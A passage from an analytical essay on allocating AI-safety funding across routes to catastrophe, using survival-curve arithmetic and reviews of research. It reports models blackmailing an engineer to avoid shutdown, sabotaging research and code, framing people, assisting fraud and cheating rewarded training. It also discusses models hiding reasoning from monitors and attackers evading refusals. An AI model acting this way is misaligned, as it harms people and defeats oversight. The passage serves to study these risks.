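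When the thresholds are known, a small funder should look for a route that is nearly blocked. Suppose each route has a threshold of 20 units and a floor of 50%, and others have put 16 units on one route and 10 on another. A funder with 5 units can finish blocking the first route and double the overall chance of survival, but the same money would achieve nothing elsewhere.

The small top-up is worth much less if a larger funder was about to pay to finish blocking the route anyway. It then only frees the larger funder's money, so its value depends on where that money goes next.

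If the threshold is uncertain, the small funder should decide whether to stay with the old route by the same reasoning as the adaptive funder in the last section. After 16 units without success, another 5 will certainly block the route if its threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. If the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, another 5 units have only a 4% chance of blocking the route, so the money should go to an untouched one.

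A gap too large for the small funder to fill alone can be the better choice if the gift might attract others. Suppose one route has a floor of 80%, and blocking it would take 4 units and multiply survival by 1.25. Another has a floor of 20%, and blocking it would take 8 units and multiply survival by 5. The funder does better to give its 5 units to the second route if the chance that this leads someone else to add the missing 3 is more than 1 in 16.

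### Which route to finish first

Budgets usually arrive year by year, so two plans that end with the same totals can protect people for different lengths of time. Suppose two routes each take 10 units to block, the budget is 10 units a year, and each open route carries a 20% risk of catastrophe a year. Working on both at once blocks both after two years, and the chance of surviving until then is 0.8⁴ = 41.0%. Working on one at a time blocks the first after one year and the second after two, which raises the chance to 0.8³ = 51.2%.

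The difference comes from the total number of years that routes stay open, which is four with parallel work and three with work in sequence. With five routes that each take one year's budget to block, the totals are 25 and 15 years. If each open route carries a 5% yearly risk, the chance of surviving all five years is 27.7% with parallel work and 46.3% with work in sequence.

When routes differ, the funder has to choose an order. Putting route i ahead of route j keeps j open for longer, by the time it takes to block i. If hᵢ is the yearly loss of log survival while route i is open, i should come first when

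hᵢ/Tᵢ > hⱼ/Tⱼ

This is a ranking by value per unit, which did badly in the knapsack problem. It works here because funding continues until every route is blocked, so the funder only chooses the order. With a single budget of 100 units, the best plan blocked routes B and C and left A open. If the floors of 20%, 30% and 30% for A, B and C are instead yearly chances of survival, and 100 units arrive every year until all three routes are blocked, the funder should start with A.

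If partial work brings some quick gains, an early deadline can make it better to work on several routes at once than in sequence. Suppose a route's survival chance is 50% with no effort, 65% with 2.5 units, 70% with 5, 75% with 7.5 and 100% with 10. The budget is again 10 units a year for two routes, and all the danger comes at a single date, such as the release of a very capable AI system.

| Date of the danger | In sequence | In parallel |
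|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 42.3% |
| 12 months | 50% | 49% |
| 18 months | 70% | 56.3% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |

At six months, the sequential plan has left one route untouched, and the quick gains there would have been worth more than further work on the other. A funder who doesn't know the date can spend the first six months getting the quick gains on both routes, then finish them one at a time. This gives 42.3% at six months and 48.8% at twelve, and by fifteen months it has caught up with the sequential plan.

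## What is known about returns to work on AI risk

The best plan depends on the shape of the survival curve, and all the curves in the examples were invented. Nobody has measured one for any route to an AI catastrophe. Doing so would require comparing survival rates across many similar worlds with different amounts of safety work. The existing evidence is indirect and consists of arguments about how research progresses, experiments on current AI systems, and the assumptions in economists' models.

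### What the threshold is a threshold of

People who say that safety work has a threshold may mean that a research field needs a minimum number of people, that a problem needs a complete solution, or that a safeguard needs a minimum strength. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

The most modest claim is that returns to research rise while a field is small and fall as it grows. The first few people to join make each other more productive because they can check each other's results and share tools, while later recruits find that others have taken the best projects. This is plausible, but it favours concentration only while a field is new. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, and they think the number has certainly grown since. Alignment research as a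 whole is probably past the stage of rising returns. Returns could still be rising on a neglected route, where a grant for one person might achieve less than a fifth of what a grant for five would.

The claim about complete solutions is much stronger. If alignment research lowers the risk only once somebody has a method that works on the most capable systems, half a method is worth nothing and the survival curve is a step. Some people conclude that the field should put all its effort into the most promising approach. Betting on one approach to alignment is compatible with also spending money on biological misuse, because approaches to alignment are alternatives and one success may be enough, whereas every route to catastrophe has to be blocked.

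A safeguard can need a minimum strength to work, even if the research behind it is finished. DNA screening that covers only some suppliers, for example, can fall short of that minimum. The minimum depends on what an opponent can do, so it can rise while the safeguard stays the same.

### Breakthroughs and small steps

The case for a complete solution often rests on the view that a research field has one hard central problem, and that most work on lesser problems is wasted until somebody solves it, because the solution changes the methods everyone uses. If the techniques that align today's models don't carry over to systems far beyond human ability, years spent improving them may leave the final risk almost unchanged.

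Many fields don't seem to work like this. Machine learning has advanced through better data, network designs, training algorithms and chips, which different people can improve separately and then combine. Defenders of the central-problem view reply that somebody had already solved the hard problem in such fields, so only small steps remained. They may be right, but the reply is hard to act on, because people in a field often can't tell whether its central problem has been solved. Whether a field seems to advance in small steps may also depend on the period one looks at. Robotics has had a series of bottlenecks, including gearboxes, motors and, more recently, vision and batteries. Its progress can look like waiting for one bottleneck to clear over five years, but more like a succession of moderate steps over thirty.

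Small steps do not guarantee diminishing returns. If ten improvements each raise a system's performance by 20%, together they multiply it by 6.2, and the tenth adds about five times as much as the first. But if ten safeguards each halve a risk that starts at 100%, the first removes 50 percentage points and the tenth removes about 0.1. An argument that returns to safety work diminish because the work is incremental therefore also needs a claim about how the increments combine.

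Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has placed opinions about how hard alignment is on a scale. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science), to impossible. The steam engine and Apollo differ mainly in how much work they took. A problem like P versus NP may need an idea that nobody has had, and ten times the budget might not produce it.

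Suppose that people have done 10,000 person-years of work on alignment so far, and that the total needed is 20,000 if alignment is like making steam engines safe and 2 million if it is like Apollo. Suppose also that the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between those two figures on a logarithmic scale. The next doubling of work then has no chance of finishing the job, and each doubling after that has a 15% chance. Even this range is too narrow for alignment to pass Cotton-Barratt's test of a very uncertain problem, because each tenfold range within it holds half the probability. For alignment to pass, at least 40% of the probability would have to lie below 20,000 or above 2 million.

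### Safeguards that face many attempts

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that no single brilliant insight will make AI safe. Barak expects safety to come from several layers of defence and a lot of work on infrastructure before and after a system's release. One of the essay's comparisons is with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, which is about 9% a year if the decline was steady. Barak considers AI harder because there may not be 50 years to make it safe, and because it has no single measure of success comparable to landing safely.

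This supports gradual returns, but some of Barak's other examples suggest thresholds, because knowing about a flaw protects people only after someone does the work of adopting a fix. Finding a software flaw helps little if there is no secure way to send a fix to the affected machines. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data has not been altered, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

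Barak also argues that for truly dangerous uses, detecting an attacker matters more than refusing a request. An attacker facing refusals needs to succeed only once, but an attacker facing detection has to escape notice every time. The two safeguards therefore have very different returns. Suppose an attacker makes 100 requests and the safeguard works on each one independently:

| Chance that the safeguard works on one request | Refuses all 100 | Detects at least one |
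|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | almost 0% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 0.003% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 36.6% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | almost 100% |

Refusal achieves almost nothing until it is very reliable, while even weak detection is useful. Improving refusals from 5% to 90% would be great technical progress but would hardly affect this attacker. The figures somewhat overstate the value of detection, because somebody still has to investigate the warning in time, and many people ask the same questions for harmless reasons. A safeguard may also tend to respond to repeated requests in the same way, which would make detection weaker and refusal stronger than the table suggests.

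A threshold of this kind can arise because the attacker keeps trying, even when the research advances smoothly, without breakthroughs. If each unit of effort halves the refusal system's error rate, starting from 100%, the chance of stopping all 100 requests rises along an S-shaped curve, from 4% after five units to 46% after seven and 91% after ten.

### Preparing for the worst case

In an essay on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith argues that it is probably not the best use of additional resources to aim for methods that would work however hard alignment turned out to be. He distinguishes the *problem profile* from the *competence profile*. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that nobody can change, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. The competence profile is the range of such facts that our civilisation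 could handle. The overall chance of failure is an average over possible problem profiles.

If each problem profile has its own threshold, the funder does not know which threshold applies, as in the earlier examples. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment takes 10 units of effort, a 40% chance that it takes 30, and a 20% chance that it takes 200. Thirty units of ordinary work then give an 80% chance of success. A programme that aims for provable safety in every case, and achieves nothing until it has put in 200 units, would have no chance of success with the same 30.

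The advice depends on those probabilities, and Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard. If there is an 80% chance that alignment takes 200 units, and a 10% chance of each of the other two cases, the 30 units give only a 20% chance of success. Carlsmith thinks improving our prospects in the hard cases is still worthwhile, and objects to plans that amount to accepting death if the problem is hard.

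Carlsmith's simplified model of AI safety has its own threshold. A developer is safe as long as its most powerful system stays within its *safety range*, the level of capability it can handle safely. Research can extend the range, but the developer can also hold back its most powerful systems. The amount of safety research needed therefore depends on how fast capabilities advance. A funder who can't afford to reach the threshold may be able to lower it by paying for work on restraint, such as ways to verify an agreement between rival companies.

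### Training that carries over to new situations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier tests had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, took misaligned actions in 22% of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

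| Additional training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last kind of training, a person faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. Training on advice still carried over to the test, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained this way also had the best overall misbehaviour score in a broader automated assessment. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

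In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described. The return to one kind of alignment work therefore depends on what other work people have already done.

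*Teaching Claude Why* suggests diminishing returns to the amount of training data, but something like a threshold in its quality. With the better reasoning, the first 29 million tokens removed 19 percentage points of misbehaviour and the next 56 million removed only 2. The quality of the data mattered more than the amount. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Somebody who had done everything except that step might have concluded that training on advice hardly worked.

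Neither pattern is a survival curve. Token counts measure the resources used to apply a method and leave out the work of discovering it, which involved trying many versions. To convert a rate of misbehaviour in fictional tests into a chance of catastrophe, we need to know how often a dangerous opportunity would arise and what would happen if the model took it. Suppose there are 100 independent opportunities and the real rate of misbehaviour is the same as in the test. The last column adds a 50% chance that such actions could never cause a catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one is at least 50%.

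| Tokens, with better reasoning | Misaligned actions | No misaligned action in 100 opportunities | Survival with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | almost 0% | 50.0% |
| 29 million | 3% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 85 million | 1% | 36.6% | 68.3% |

Returns diminish on the test but increase in both of the last two columns. Even so, the column without the floor favours spreading effort, because each million tokens multiplies survival by less in the second stage than in the first. When the floor is included, each million multiplies survival by more in the second stage, which favours concentrating effort. Both columns use the same measurements, so the measurements can't determine how a funder should divide a budget.

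A model can score near zero on the blackmail test and still have serious problems elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

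### Partial tools and complete explanations

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside neural networks, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the results also varied greatly with the kind of training.

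How well training generalises could determine whether there is a threshold. Suppose a model must behave well in 20 kinds of situation, and training for each kind takes one unit of effort. If training for one kind doesn't help with the others, blocking the route takes 20 units, and 10 units leave half the kinds dangerous. If training for one kind also fixes 17 others, three units may be enough. The first case looks like a route with a high threshold, while the second resembles the broad projects that protect several routes at once.

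According to the same update, the team's main aim had been to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misalignment that don't appear in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

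The change of priorities may mean that returns to interpretability are more gradual than people had thought, because a partial explanation can already catch some misbehaviour. Barak had similarly argued that interpretability could help diagnose problems, for instance by showing which of two training methods leads to more deception, without being reliable enough to control a system. Alternatively, a complete explanation may still be worth far more, but the teams no longer expect to reach it in time. The first interpretation suggests that returns rise early, while the second suggests that the largest returns lie past a threshold the budget can't reach. The change of priorities is consistent with both because it reflects what researchers expect and doesn't measure what their work achieves.

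Lindsey also gives a reason to think that safeguards can lose strength. Developers can often catch a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a safeguard works only above a minimum strength, a route that was blocked last year may be open again this year. None of the plans for blocking routes one at a time included the work needed to keep them blocked.

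### The curves that economists assume

Economic models of AI risk have to turn safety effort into a chance of survival, or else avoid the question. Growiec and Prettner avoid it. Their model has two routes to disaster after an AI takeover: the AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may start with good goals but fail to correct them when circumstances change. If the probabilities are p₃ and p₄, humanity's chance of long-term survival is

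(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

which is the product rule. They then calculate what society would pay to remove these risks completely. In one case, it would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their figures show that complete safety would be extremely valuable, but the conclusion also depends on what additional spending would achieve. If the next billion dollars would leave every route below its threshold, the value of complete safety would not justify spending it. That value might instead justify a programme hundreds of times larger, or none at all. The conclusion is much better supported if early spending reduces the risk at least a little.

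Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does specify how effort reduces risk. In its model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, and the only catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger in proportion. Half of the initial rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the power devoted to safety. Doubling that power therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

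In the main scenario, safety research starts with 5% of the computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, a similar plan lowers it to 14%.

We can check what this kind of model implies for a budget with several routes. Let H be a route's *cumulative hazard*, the total danger added up over the whole period. The chance of surviving the route is

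s = e^(−H), so ln s = −H

An even split among identical routes is then best at every budget if each unit of effort removes no more hazard than the unit before. If each unit of effort halves the hazard, the chance of survival after each unit is the square root of what it was before. Starting from 1%, it rises to 10%, 31.6%, 56.2% and 75.0%. The gains grow from 9 percentage points to 21.6 and 24.6, then fall to 18.8, so the curve is S-shaped. The factor by which survival grows falls each time, from 10 to 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3, so the curve is also log-concave.

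The same is true of Gan's model when safety receives a constant share of computing power, taken from customers, and the productivity of safety research stays fixed. If several identical routes each had such a curve, the form of the equations would make the even split best whatever numbers were put into them. Anyone using the model as evidence against concentrating effort would therefore be relying on an assumption.

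Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgements. The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The productivity of safety research comes from fitting the model to another judgement, that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge loses no value as AI grows more capable. The decline in readable reasoning gives some reason to doubt this assumption, although a separate exercise in the paper relaxes it.

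Other models make different choices. In a formula that Growiec and Prettner take from earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, the hazard is proportional to

(safety goods)^(−β)

with β above zero. With no safety goods the hazard is infinite, so the floor is zero, and each further unit removes less hazard than the last. This again favours the even split. A later version by the same two economists makes the hazard proportional to x^β, where 1 − x is the share of output that society gives up for safety. If everything else in the formula stays fixed, the result depends on the exponent. When β is 2, giving up the first half of output removes 75% of the hazard and giving up the rest removes 25%. When β is ½, the first half removes 29% and the rest removes 71%, so returns increase.

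Gan also cites a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which developers race against a fixed safety threshold. To choose among economic models with diminishing returns, increasing returns or a threshold, a funder would need evidence about how much hazard each successive unit of safety work removes.
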